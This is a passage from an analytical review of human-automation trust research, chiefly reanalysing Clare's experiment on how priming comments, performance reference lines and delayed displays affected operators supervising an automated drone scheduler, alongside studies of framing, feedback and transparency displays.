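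Accurate information does not always persuade people to use a better aid. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain at a US Army base, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. They saw a computer's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the computer's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

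The result was different when students saw the computer's answer first. Students in the three groups knew that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. They were wrong 27% of the time when the computer was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, with the same pattern in all three groups. This difference shows only that the computer's answers influenced the students. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret it as overreliance, but sensible reliance can produce a much larger difference, because a student who always followed a 90% accurate computer would be wrong whenever it was wrong and never otherwise.

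### Framing and unrelated cues

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) tested nearly 275 students in three experiments on a visual detection task and found that people preferred to rely on themselves. Students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but were more likely to neglect the automated aids in practice. Dzindolet and colleagues explain the contradiction by suggesting that people expect automation to be perfect, which would make an ordinary error look like a serious fault.

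Clare cites this work, along with a 2005 study by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan, as evidence that framing can subtly influence reliance. The favourable version told people that the aid usually made about half as many errors as most participants, and the unfavourable version told them that it usually made about 10 errors in 200 trials. These statements give different information. The first implies that the aid is better than the reader is likely to be, while the second gives the aid's accuracy, 95%, but leaves readers to guess their own. People who read the first version therefore had a better reason to rely on the aid, and any difference in their behaviour may have come from that information rather than from the framing.

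*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a purer test of how a system's description affects trust. Thirty people each took 16 short trips in a simulated self-driving car. At a junction, the car suggested braking or driving on, and the person had seven seconds to choose. The suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the person's group. Before each trip, people read a sentence about the car's chance of success or its chance of failure. The 75% group, for example, read that the car had either "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure.

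The wording had no significant effect on trust or on how often people followed the suggestion. Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 with the positive wording and 3.56 with the negative one (p = 0.092), a small difference in the unexpected direction. However, framing had little chance to affect what people did, because they could see for themselves whether a pedestrian was about to cross, and 98% of their decisions were correct. The three groups followed the suggestions 100%, 76% and 52% of the time, almost exactly as often as the suggestions were right. An operator who cannot easily check a plan might pay more attention to how someone described the scheduler.

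Some researchers have used cues that carry no information about the automation's reliability. Rice, Trafimow and colleagues, in *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior*, found that positive or negative images had an extended effect on how much people said they trusted others and how they behaved towards them. Clare describes a 2008 experiment by Rice's group in which people saw positive or negative images of automation before using an aid to identify targets. Those who saw positive images were faster and more accurate. But the aid was always right, so trusting it more could only help. With an imperfect scheduler, the same images could instead make an operator miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating users' trust of autonomous products with affective priming*, people saw emotional pictures before using an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker.

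### What people expect of AI

People also bring expectations of their own, and a description may not change them much. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested whether believing in an AI's help has effects by itself. In two online experiments, people solved word puzzles after reading that an AI would analyse their webcam image and choose puzzles to suit them. These descriptions raised their expectations. In the second experiment, people also rated their own performance more highly. Error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment.

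Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to create the opposite effect. Their analysis covered 64 people who had to identify letters that flashed on a screen. Participants wore electrodes on their fingers and believed that an AI would use their stress levels to adjust the pace of the task, but there was no AI. One group read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. The other read that it was unreliable and risky, and had made performance worse.

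Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. They also did very slightly better when the screen showed it as active, averaging 604 milliseconds per response instead of 611 and answering 90.1% correctly instead of 89.4%. Kloft and colleagues conclude that people are biased in favour of AI and that negative descriptions do not change their expectations.

This conclusion is too strong. The group given the negative description rated the AI's effect on their performance about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a full point. Everyone read one description or the other, so the experiment cannot show what people would have expected without either. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task.

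In a follow-up online study, 90 people read only the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This half expected less of the AI than the others did, averaging 4.6 rather than 5.1 on a scale where 4 is neutral. They still expected to be faster with the AI, but no longer expected to give significantly more correct answers. Some of the apparent resistance to negative descriptions therefore probably came from people who had not taken them in.

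In a study of computer mice, telling people that AI would help them raised their expectations considerably but had almost no effect on their results. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets in three rounds, using the same ordinary mouse each time. Before one round, students read that AI would predict and correct their movements. Before another, they read that it would use signals from a sensor under their other hand. On a seven-point scale, average expected performance was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each "AI" version. Speed, accuracy and workload ratings did not differ significantly, but most students reported noticing some help from the AI, and none suspected a trick.

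When clicking on a target, however, students had to move the mouse themselves whatever they believed about the AI, so they didn't have to decide whether to rely on it. An operator who supervises robots chooses whether to accept a plan, change it or create a search task, so expectations can affect the outcome in more ways.

### The experiment with 48 operators

Clare's 2013 experiment tested whether other users' opinions could change those choices. The 48 operators were students and researchers at MIT, aged 18 to 32, and 35 were men. In a 3 × 2 × 2 design, Clare varied the comments operators read about the automated scheduler (favourable, unfavourable or none), the reference line on their performance display (high or low) and the timing of that display (up to date or two minutes late).

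Each operator flew two missions in random order, one with the late display and one without, and had the same comments and reference line in both. Each version of the comments therefore had 16 operators and 32 missions.

Operators first worked through a slide-based tutorial. Those in the two priming groups then read a passage of six real quotations from people in an earlier experiment. The favourable quotations described the scheduler as fast, intuitive, easy to use and smart. In the unfavourable ones, people disagreed with its plans, complained about poor decisions and wished they could assign tasks by hand. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) gives an example of each: "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with" and "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler."

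Training also included a 15-minute practice session with the experimenter and a short test, which everyone passed on the first attempt. The two 20-minute missions had the same format as those in the earlier experiment with 30 operators. The rules of engagement determined when operators were allowed to destroy hostile targets. In each mission, operators did not know the allegiance of four of the ten targets until intelligence about them arrived by chat. Operators earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $100 gift card.

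Operators rated their trust in the scheduler after the practice mission. During each mission, they used a small window to rate performance, expectations and trust from 1 to 7, first after one minute and then every two minutes. They completed the 12-item trust questionnaire at the end of the experiment.

### Effects on trust

Favourable comments raised trust. Unfavourable comments did not lower it significantly compared with no comments at all.

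| Comparison | Trust before the missions | Average trust during the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable comments compared with none | 13.8% higher (p = 0.010) | 14.9% higher (p = 0.009) |
| Favourable comments compared with unfavourable | 20.7% higher (p = 0.002) | 24.2% higher (p < 0.001) |
| Unfavourable comments compared with none | No significant difference (p = 0.420) | No significant difference (p = 0.300) |

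Clare suggests that the quotations may have been too weak, or that operators will trust automation more because of what they hear about it but will trust it less only after working with it. The percentages give little support to the second explanation. They imply that the group given unfavourable comments trusted the automation less than the group given no comments, by about 6% before the missions and about 7% during them. With 16 people per group, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected.

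The practice mission may also have hidden part of the effect. Every operator had spent 15 minutes with the scheduler before the first rating, so those who had read nothing may already have noticed some of the faults that the unfavourable comments described.

The final questionnaire showed no significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.371), which Clare takes as evidence that the effect of priming does not last. But the gap in ratings between the groups with favourable and unfavourable comments was 20.7% before the two missions and averaged 24.2% during them. The effect could have disappeared shortly before operators filled in the questionnaire, and the average could hide this, but it is at least as likely that the questionnaire and the single ratings measured different things.

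The comments also affected operators' other ratings. Operators who had read favourable comments expected 13.1% more of the system than those who had read unfavourable ones (p = 0.001). The group with unfavourable comments rated the system's performance 9.9% lower (p = 0.031). Yet the teams supervised by the favourable group covered no more ground. Praise may have made operators view everything about the system more kindly, and some may also have guessed what answers the experimenter hoped for.

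When Clare tested the CHAS model, his prediction assumed that the comments would change only initial trust, but the favourable comments also raised expectations. In the model, higher expectations lead to lower trust and more intervention, so these comments may have partly cancelled the effect he was trying to produce.

### Effects on performance

The teams covered 63.0% of the area on average, compared with 56.2% in the mission with the obedient operator. In 16 of the 96 missions, they covered less than 56.2%. The best operator reached 85.0%. Clare had predicted the most coverage with unfavourable comments and the least with favourable ones, but coverage was almost identical in the three groups (p = 0.984).

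The groups did differ in how often they destroyed the wrong targets. In 14 missions, an operator destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules of engagement did not allow it. This happened in 11 of the 32 missions flown by operators who had read unfavourable comments, and in 3 of the other 64.

Clare reports this difference as significant (p = 0.002), but his test included only the 14 missions with a mistake, so it could not properly compare how often each group made one. Counting people makes more sense than counting missions, because one person's two missions are likely to be similar. The 11 missions must have involved at least six operators. If they involved exactly six, and the other three missions involved three more, Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.04. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the possibility is not negligible,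 because mistakes were one of five performance measures and testing several makes a false positive more likely.

Clare offers three explanations. Operators with low trust may have become frustrated and broken the rules. Their low expectations may have become self-fulfilling, although everyone knew that following the rules counted towards the prize. Clare prefers the third, that they had less spare mental capacity and so missed or misunderstood a rule, or wrongly labelled a target as hostile.

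He supports this with operators' response times to chat messages. Operators who had read unfavourable comments took 61% longer to answer a question in the fifth minute, and 46% longer in the eleventh, than those who had read favourable ones. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three timed tasks. The slower group may not have been short of capacity, however, since their utilization was not significantly higher and people also answer chat messages slowly when they are looking elsewhere.

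A change in attention could explain both the slow answers and the mistakes. Operators who doubted the scheduler may have watched its plans and the map more closely and the chat window less. New rules of engagement and intelligence about unknown targets arrived by chat, so these operators would have been more likely to miss them. Clare could have tested this with an eye tracker but did not use one.

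### The 10% gain among gamers

Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the experiment in 2015 as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. According to the abstract, priming had "a substantial impact on system performance", and lowering gamers' initial trust "to a more appropriate level" improved performance by 10% compared with gamers whose trust the researchers had tried to raise.

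The 10% figure comes from a comparison of 11 people. Clare classed the 18 operators who played video games at least once a week as gamers. Five of them had read unfavourable comments, six had read favourable ones and seven had read none. On average, teams covered 66.0% of the area when their operators had read unfavourable comments and 59.6% when they had read favourable ones. The difference of 6.4 percentage points is a relative increase of about 10%, but it was only marginally significant (p = 0.086).

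The case for a real effect rests mainly on what the gamers did. Compared with the six who had read favourable comments, the five who had read unfavourable ones:

- asked for new plans more often (p = 0.015)
- created more search tasks (p = 0.036)
- tended to spend less time on each new plan (p = 0.082)
- were not significantly busier overall (p = 0.325).

Operators in the best missions of the earlier experiment had behaved in much the same way, so the change could plausibly improve coverage. The result also fits the CHAS model, which had predicted 68.6% coverage with unfavourable comments and 60.3% with favourable ones. Among gamers who saw the low reference line, the difference in coverage was significant (p = 0.046), but each group had only four people.

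Clare argues that gamers tend to overtrust automation and that the unfavourable comments corrected this. Gamers started with more trust than the other operators (p = 0.024), and over the mission their trust fell to about the same level. As another explanation, he suggests that action games teach people to manipulate automated characters and vehicles, and that the comments may have triggered that habit.

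The statistical evidence is even weaker than the p-value of 0.086 suggests, because the analysis treated each gamer's two missions as if different people had flown them, giving a sample of 22 instead of 11. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations, counting each person once, gives a p-value between about 0.12 and 0.26, depending on how similar each person's two missions were. The tests of gamers' behaviour counted missions the same way, so they also overstate the strength of the evidence.

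Clare predicted the direction of the difference before the experiment, but for all operators. He had reasons to look at gamers separately, since they were less busy than the others and, by chance, more of them were in the group with the low reference line. Still, he looked for the effect among gamers after collecting data that showed no effect overall. Checking several subgroups and outcomes makes a chance finding more likely.

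The results for non-gamers also count against using these comments in training. Average coverage was almost the same with favourable and unfavourable comments, so a gain among gamers must have come with a loss among non-gamers. Judging from the group sizes, non-gamers who had read unfavourable comments covered about three percentage points less than those who had read favourable ones. Clare found no significant difference among non-gamers, so this loss may be noise, but the gain among gamers may be too.

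How often people played games had almost no correlation with coverage (0.008), which also counts against the claim that gamers overtrust the scheduler. If overtrust reduced coverage, frequent gamers should have covered less ground unless some other skill made up for it. Higher trust alone does not show overtrust, since gamers may have had good reason to expect more from a system they could operate quickly.

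The experiment also does not show that unfavourable comments lowered gamers' trust. Before the missions, trust among the five gamers who read unfavourable comments did not differ significantly from trust among the seven who read nothing (p = 0.781). The six who read favourable comments reported 22.8% more trust than the seven who read nothing. Neither group that read comments differed significantly in coverage from the group that read nothing. If the comments had an effect, it may be that praise made some gamers too passive and criticism did little. The Psychologist nevertheless reported that unfavourable comments lowered gamers' trust and improved their performance by recalibrating that trust.

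Clare, Cummings and Repenning suggest priming operators during training and regularly throughout missions to prevent overtrust. The experiment does not justify doing this with unfavourable comments. Across all 48 operators, such comments did not increase coverage, and operators given them accounted for most of the wrongly destroyed targets. Among gamers, Clare found no significant link between the comments and these mistakes, but gamers made them in only five missions, too few to show that the comments were safe for them.

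Specific information about a system may help operators more than praise or complaints. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect decision aid in a simplified simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. People followed its advice more often and performed better when their instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used. For the MIT scheduler, a comparable instruction would explain that the vehicles plan only a short way ahead and tend to neglect remote parts of the map. Operators would then know where to put their search tasks, which they could not learn from a general complaint about poor decisions.

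## Performance displays: showing how well the team is doing

Operators keep learning about the automation during a mission, whatever they heard beforehand. A performance display shows results in real time as a score, a graph or a warning light. It can set a standard by showing the operator's score next to a target or other people's scores. It also directs attention, because operators tend to work on whatever the display measures.

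The graph in Clare's 2013 experiment plotted coverage so far as a blue line, next to a red reference line that operators believed was the average of earlier users. The simulator's previous graph had scored only planned tasks, so it did not show operators any results.

### Team scores and scores for the automation

Area coverage depends on both the scheduler and the operator, and a graph of it looks the same whichever one is causing a shortfall. Suppose a team has searched 40% of the map when 50% would be normal. The operator should create more search tasks if the scheduler keeps sending vehicles over ground already searched, but fewer if the operator has been creating tasks in poor places.

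An operator who blames the scheduler for every bad score will sometimes lose trust in software that is working well. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found something similar in an image-recognition task, where participants answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, then gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation lowered their trust more when the final result was also bad, and a correct one raised it more when they had got the answer wrong themselves. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) varied when a robot became unreliable. Drops in reliability affected both people's trust and their ratings of their own performance, and trust was more closely tied to people's own actions than to the robot's performance.

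Feedback on the automation alone should make its faults easier to identify. *Feedback on system or operator performance* (Sarter and Lu, 2019) compared two groups of ten people. One group received feedback on an automated target-identification aid, and the other received feedback on their own performance. When the aid's reliability changed, the first group adjusted their estimates of it sooner, especially if the change was large and long-lasting. Trust ratings and performance did not differ between the groups, but with so few people, the experiment would probably have missed all but a very large effect.

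The MIT scheduler is harder to score separately because there is no correct plan to compare its plans with. A designer would need to estimate what the vehicles would have achieved without the operator intervening. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the same logic to responsibility. If an operator's best policy is always to follow an alert system, the operator makes no unique contribution and has no causal responsibility for the result. By that standard, the 56.2% coverage in the obedient operator's mission should be credited entirely to the scheduler. A reference line ending at 56.2% would have shown other operators roughly how much they were adding.

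### The high and low reference lines

In Clare's experiment, the red line ended at 53.2% for half of the 48 operators, the average of the 26 lowest-scoring missions in the earlier experiment. For the other half, it ended at 76.6%, the average of the 11 highest-scoring missions. The average of earlier users was between the two, at 61.7%.

Clare's prediction, described earlier, was that the high line would raise expectations and so lead to more intervention and 4.8 percentage points more coverage.

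| Average result | Low line | High line | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the system's performance (1–7) | 5.31 | 4.88 | 0.034 |
| Expected performance (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.36 | 0.032 |
| Perceived performance gap | 6.7% | 7.6% | 0.753 |
| Trust in the scheduler (1–7) | 5.08 | 4.81 | 0.395 |
| Confidence in own performance (1–5) | 2.88 | 2.02 | < 0.001 |
| Utilization | 46.5% | 46.4% | 0.986 |
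| Area coverage | 62.8% | 63.2% | 0.961 |

Operators with the high line expected less of the system and were 30% less confident about their own performance. Their trust, interventions and coverage did not differ significantly from those of the other group. The coverage figures are uncertain by about four or five points in either direction, so a small benefit is possible, but a gain as large as the model predicted is unlikely.

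The loss of confidence is the best supported of these results, and would remain significant if each person counted once instead of twice. It may not mean much, however, because many operators may have been reporting what they had seen on the graph. Clare asked how confident they had been about their performance just after a mission in which the graph had compared them with supposedly average users. If coverage followed a bell curve, it finished above the line in only about 5% of missions with the high line, compared with about 85% of those with the low line.

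Clare attributes the lower expectations to frustration, but the wording of the question may also have contributed. Operators had to say how well they expected the system to be performing "at this moment". An operator whose team is far below the red line can think it should be doing better without expecting it to. In the CHAS model, trust falls when performance drops below the operator's standard, but operators may have answered the question with a forecast instead of that standard.

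The low-line group also happened to have more gamers, who tended to give higher ratings for expectations, performance and trust. A rough calculation from Clare's correlations suggests that this imbalance accounts for about a third of the difference in expectations. Counting each person once would also weaken the result, raising the p-value to between about 0.04 and 0.13. The high line clearly failed to raise expectations as intended, but the evidence that it lowered them is weak.

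### How operators responded to their scores

In written comments, 79% of operators with the high line described pressure to improve or frustration with their results, compared with 13% of those with the low line. None of the operators with the high line wrote that the graph made them feel they were doing well, but 46% of the other group did.

Operators responded to a bad score in opposite ways. One wanted "to constantly change my plans" until the blue line on the graph rose, while another gave up on the graph because they were always below the reference line. Responses to a good score also varied. One operator with the low reference line "probably slacked off", and another switched to tracking targets once coverage was above average. Across both groups, 58% of operators said that the graph had changed their behaviour, but Clare found no significant difference between the groups in any measure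 of intervention. The operators' different responses could have cancelled out in the group averages.

A target is more likely to increase useful effort when operators think they can reach it and know what to do differently. The high line met neither condition for many operators. It ended 20 points above what the scheduler achieved alone, and the graph did not show which areas the vehicles were neglecting. The low line was too easy to reach, because even an operator who just followed the scheduler could expect to finish slightly above it.

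The graph also conflicted with the operators' orders. The rules of engagement made coverage the top priority at the start, then asked for searches in two particular parts of the map. After ten minutes, tracking targets came first, and after 15, destroying hostile ones. The graph continued to show only coverage. An operator who followed the rules therefore had good reason to let coverage suffer in the second half of the mission, which is when the two groups' ratings of the system's performance separated. (The thesis gives p = 0.001 for this change over time, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.03.)

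Targets can have this effect even without a graph. In the experiment by Sato and colleagues described earlier, students who had to beat their practice score on one task spent less time looking at another. A display that showed only the current priority, or gave tracking and coverage equal space, would be less likely to reward operators for ignoring their orders.

Late in the mission, operators with the high line responded faster to messages. They answered a chat question in the 17th minute after an average of 12.1 seconds, compared with 18.7 for the other group (p = 0.003). When asked by message in the 16th minute to create a search task in a particular part of the map, they did so after 20.6 seconds, compared with 32.7 for the other group (p = 0.006). Response times to three earlier messages did not differ significantly.

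Clare doubts that these operators had more spare capacity. He suggests that they were concentrating harder, or that frustration with the search had made them fixate on the chat window. The request for a search task fits the first explanation better, since operators worried about coverage would have a reason to act on the request quickly. Clare's data cannot show whether operators were turning away from a bad score or trying to improve it.

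### Blame for a poor team score

Clare concluded that the high line led some operators to blame poor results entirely on the scheduler. One wrote that performance depended mostly on the scheduler and that much of it was "out of my control". The ratings suggest that others blamed themselves. Operators with the high line reported 30% less confidence in their own performance but only about 5% less trust in the scheduler, and the difference in trust could easily be due to chance.

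*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 people in total, about harmful mistakes where it was unclear how two partners shared responsibility. Participants assigned more responsibility to a person working with an AI than to a person working with another human. This held even when they imagined themselves in the team, although they were easier on themselves than on others. The studies compared two kinds of partner, so they do not show that people blame the human more than the AI. Most participants had less reason to defend themselves than the MIT operators did, because they were judging imagined situations. The MIT operators had also tried to improve the search and seen their efforts fail, which gave them evidence against the scheduler that a reader of a short scenario does not have.

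How a system presents its parts can also change whom people blame. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), a single robot appeared to contain two agents, Ping and Pong. When the agents divided the robot between them, 8 of 12 people blamed Pong for a sorting mistake. When the agents shared the robot, 8 of 12 blamed both. The difference was significant for this task (p = 0.04) but not for a second one (p = 0.29), and the groups were very small.

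The way automation attributes blame for its errors may affect people's opinions of it more than their reliance on it. In *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), 147 people played five rounds of an image-classification game with an automated partner. After each round, a message attributed the software's errors to the software itself, its developers or a third-party algorithm. People viewed the software more favourably when the message blamed the software than when it blamed the developers. But the number of images they gave it to classify, which affected their pay, depended on its reliability, and the type of blame had no detectable effect.

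A robot team's display could avoid some of this argument by separating the causes of a poor score. It could show, for example, how much ground the vehicles had searched twice, how many requested search tasks were still waiting, and how long new plans had waited for approval. The operator would then have something specific to fix, and would less often have to choose between blaming the software and blaming themselves.

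### A prediction revised after the results

After the experiment, Clare reran the CHAS model. The perceived performance gap was only 13% larger with the high line than with the low one, so he lowered the assumed rise in initial expectations from 56% to 13%. The model then predicted coverage within one standard error of the observed average in both groups. He concluded that it captured the effect of the actual change in expectations.

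But the 13% was the relative difference between gaps of 6.7% and 7.6%, not the change in expectations. If performance stayed the same, raising expectations by 13% would widen a 6.7% gap to about 17%, rather than to 7.6%. Operators with the high line reported expectations about 6% lower than the other group did, and with a decrease as input, the model would have predicted less coverage with the high line.

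The revised prediction is also easy to get right. Coverage was almost identical in the two groups, so a model in which the display had no effect would fit at least as well. Clare chose the new setting from the same experiment, after seeing its results. A new group of operators with a more achievable line, which he recommends trying, would be a better test.

### A graph that was two minutes late

In one of each operator's two missions, the blue line appeared two minutes late. Clare chose two minutes because changes of 30 seconds had little effect in the model, and people in pilot tests noticed the longer delay. The model predicted that coverage would be three percentage points lower when the line was late.

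Clare reports no significant difference in coverage (p = 0.486), but teams covered more on average with the late graph (65.1%) than with the up-to-date one (60.8%), the opposite of the prediction. An ordinary paired comparison of those averages would give a p-value of about 0.015 or less, unless people who did well in one mission tended to do badly in the other.

The discrepancy probably comes from the statistical test. Clare adjusted for operators' scores on a questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking, and let the effect of the delay vary with those scores. Such a test estimates the effect for a person who scored zero, unless the analyst first subtracts the average score from everyone's. Operators' scores ranged from 141 to 229, so that estimate would be a poor guide to how the delay affected any of them.

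The same problem may affect the tracking results. Operators tracked targets 90.0% of the time with the up-to-date graph and 85.8% with the late one, but this overall difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.968). Clare instead reported that the delay reduced tracking under two of the six combinations of comments and reference line, with eight people in each. The averages suggest a more general drop.

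Operators also relabelled unknown targets less accurately when the graph was late (52.6% correct) than when it was up to date (71.4%, p = 0.002). Clare interprets this as a sign of lower situation awareness. However, the graph contained no information about targets, and operators answered chat questions about the mission with nearly the same accuracy in both conditions (64.7% and 64.0%).

A late graph might have made operators concentrate on coverage at the expense of targets. That would explain all three differences, but operators did not create significantly more search tasks or replan more often. Alternatively, the two missions may have differed in difficulty, since each had its own targets and messages. Clare did not compare response times between the late and up-to-date graphs because the messages differed and came at different times, which suggests that one mission always had the late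 graph and the other always had the up-to-date one. If so, the differences may have arisen because the late-graph mission had targets that were harder to track and relabel, and ground that was easier to cover.

Even with identical missions, the delay would have been a weak test of late information, because operators could still follow the search on the map's shaded overlay, which also showed where to put the next search task. The overlay was on by default. Only 11 of the 48 operators ever turned it off, and all 11 turned it back on. Clare suggests repeating the experiment without the overlay, or delaying everything on the screen as a slow communications link would.

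### Live feedback on the robot

Experiments with single robots have tested more direct feedback on the automation. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), people guided a robot along a path while doing other tasks, and could change how much control they left to it. The robot became unreliable at different points. Twelve people received no feedback on its condition, and 16 saw one of two kinds of indicator.

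Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Designing Robots for Humans* that feedback did not affect trust. It helped people decide when to leave control to the robot, but they switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Designers should want feedback on individual failures to improve decisions without changing trust, since the operator can then respond to the current problem without changing their opinion of the robot.

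The people without feedback were 37 on average and those with it were 22, so age or experience with computers could explain some of the differences. Accounts of the wider project disagree. The project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that status feedback can improve trust while increasing workload. It also reports that people trusted the robot more when they had less situation awareness, which is a good reason not to judge a display by how much trust it produces.

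*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) found that the effect of feedback on trust depends on its form. People shared control of a robot while receiving sparse or detailed feedback, in pictures or sound. Only sparse visual feedback significantly raised trust, and only when the robot was sorting objects, where trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52. In a shelving task, the same feedback raised average trust from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant. The two increases were nearly the same size, so the study gives little reason to think that the feedback works for sorting but not for shelving.

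Feedback can also lower trust. In another experiment described by Khan and Buck, 57 people played a drone game in which warnings helped them avoid system failures. After each warning, half of them learned whether it had been true or false. They trusted the system less than the other half did and reported fewer positive emotions and more hostility and loneliness, although face-analysis software detected less fear in them. Khan and Buck suggest that feedback could prevent overreliance, and that designers could withhold it if they want operators to trust a system more.

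Lower trust alone does not support either suggestion. Feedback improves calibration if it lowers trust when warnings are unreliable but not when they are reliable. Khan and Buck varied reliability but report only that feedback lowered trust overall. Withholding accurate feedback to raise trust would leave operators less able to tell when to trust the system. Williams and colleagues plan a robot that would estimate its supervisor's trust and adjust its behaviour to guide that trust to an appropriate level. This raises a related problem, because somebody still has to decide what level is appropriate, and the supervisor needs enough information to disagree.

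These effects may differ outside a simulator. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people working with virtual robots based their trust on how reliable the alerts were and how well the system performed. People working with real robots formed trust differently, and one participant said they mostly trusted the robots because they were physically in the room. A score on a screen may therefore influence trust more in an experiment like Clare's than it would with real robots.

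Yanco recommends giving feedback only when a robot is failing. This would spare the operator of a large team from watching indicators that nearly always show the same thing. But operators must then treat silence as a sign that all is well, so a robot that doesn't detect its own failure gets no attention. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested whether AI agents that act in physical environments can judge their own progress, including after unexpected changes. It concludes that current models are not reliable enough at this to support calibrated trust. The MIT simulator could count searched cells exactly, but a real robot that reports its own success may be wrong. Operators of real teams therefore need independent evidence of results, such as a camera image or a second robot's check, especially when the display shows no problem.

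## Displays that show the automation's reasons and confidence

A score shows an operator how well the team is doing, but not why the software made a particular choice. Some operators in Clare's 2013 experiment lost trust when a vehicle took a path they did not expect, although the scheduler may have been allowing for fuel. To prevent such misunderstandings, designers use transparency displays, which show the automation's reasons, confidence or predictions as well as its output.

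Much of the research uses three levels of transparency that Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes level 1 as the automation's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind its choices, and level 3 adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that outcome is. The levels match the three parts of situation awareness.

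Suppose an operator creates a search task in the north-east of the map, and the nearest drone turns south-west. The drone has fuel for 11 minutes. It would need four minutes to reach the search area, three to search it and five to return to base, or 12 in total. The drone is now two minutes from base, and refuelling takes three.

| Level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The drone has fuel for 11 minutes. It is flying to base and will then go to the search area. |
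| 2 | The search needs 12 minutes of fuel, including the return to base, so the drone has to refuel first. |
| 3 | The drone should reach the search area in 10 minutes, or 13 if the headwind strengthens. If it went now, it would run out of fuel one minute from base. |

With level 1 alone, the operator may conclude that the scheduler has made a mistake. Level 2 lets the operator compare the scheduler's reason with what they know. For instance, if a one-minute look at the area would be enough, the trip would take only ten minutes and the drone could go now. Level 3 shows how long the search must wait, which helps the operator decide whether the search is urgent enough to change the plan.

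### Three displays for a ground robot

Boyce and colleagues tested the levels on 45 students, 15 per display. The students watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it. The simplest display had coloured icons for the robot's battery, perception, mechanical condition and communications. The second also marked zones that could help or harm the robot, such as rough terrain or an area with radio jamming. The third added the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route and showed which zones were uncertain.

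| Average result | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that all groups could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Correct answers about why the robot's condition had worsened | 30.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Trust before watching the robot (modified Jian scale) | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust afterwards | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

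The large difference in the second row is unsurprising, because the simplest display did not contain the answer. Boyce and colleagues left that question out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions that everyone could answer, the groups' overall scores were almost the same. Extra information helped students explain what had happened to the robot, but there is little evidence that it improved their awareness of anything else. Workload did not differ significantly, although with only 15 students per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

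Trust rose only with the second display. The change in trust differed among the groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly, and a second trust questionnaire showed no such effect (p = 0.677). Boyce and colleagues conclude that clear displays increased trust, but these results are too weak to support that conclusion. They acknowledge that the sample was too small and that the experiment is better treated as a pilot.

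The students could not give the robot orders, so the experiment did not measure reliance. Also, because the robot followed a fixed path, the second display explained why the robot's condition changed. But an operator deciding whether to accept a plan needs to know why the automation chose that plan.

### Telling good advice from bad

Displayed reasons are meant to help operators judge each recommendation separately, which would give their trust what Lee and See call specificity. If they do, operators should accept more good advice and reject more bad advice. A display that only made the automation look convincing would lead operators to accept more advice, whether good or bad.

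In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used a task that can distinguish these effects. Software called the Recommender advised students which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, all of which could change with conditions along the route, such as rain.

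The basic display showed the weight given to each of these measures. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the Recommender ranked first on each measure, with a bar chart of its calculations and the conditions it had included. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions. When it was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and students could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

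In the first of two experiments, 73 students accepted 88% of the good recommendations with the basic display and 92% with the fuller one. They did not reject significantly more of the bad recommendations with the fuller display. Four in five missions came with a good recommendation, so the gain amounts to about three more correct decisions per hundred missions.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six experiments their group had run with this task. On average, fuller information helped people distinguish good advice from bad, but only because they accepted more good advice. They were no better at rejecting bad advice and were more inclined to agree with the software. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

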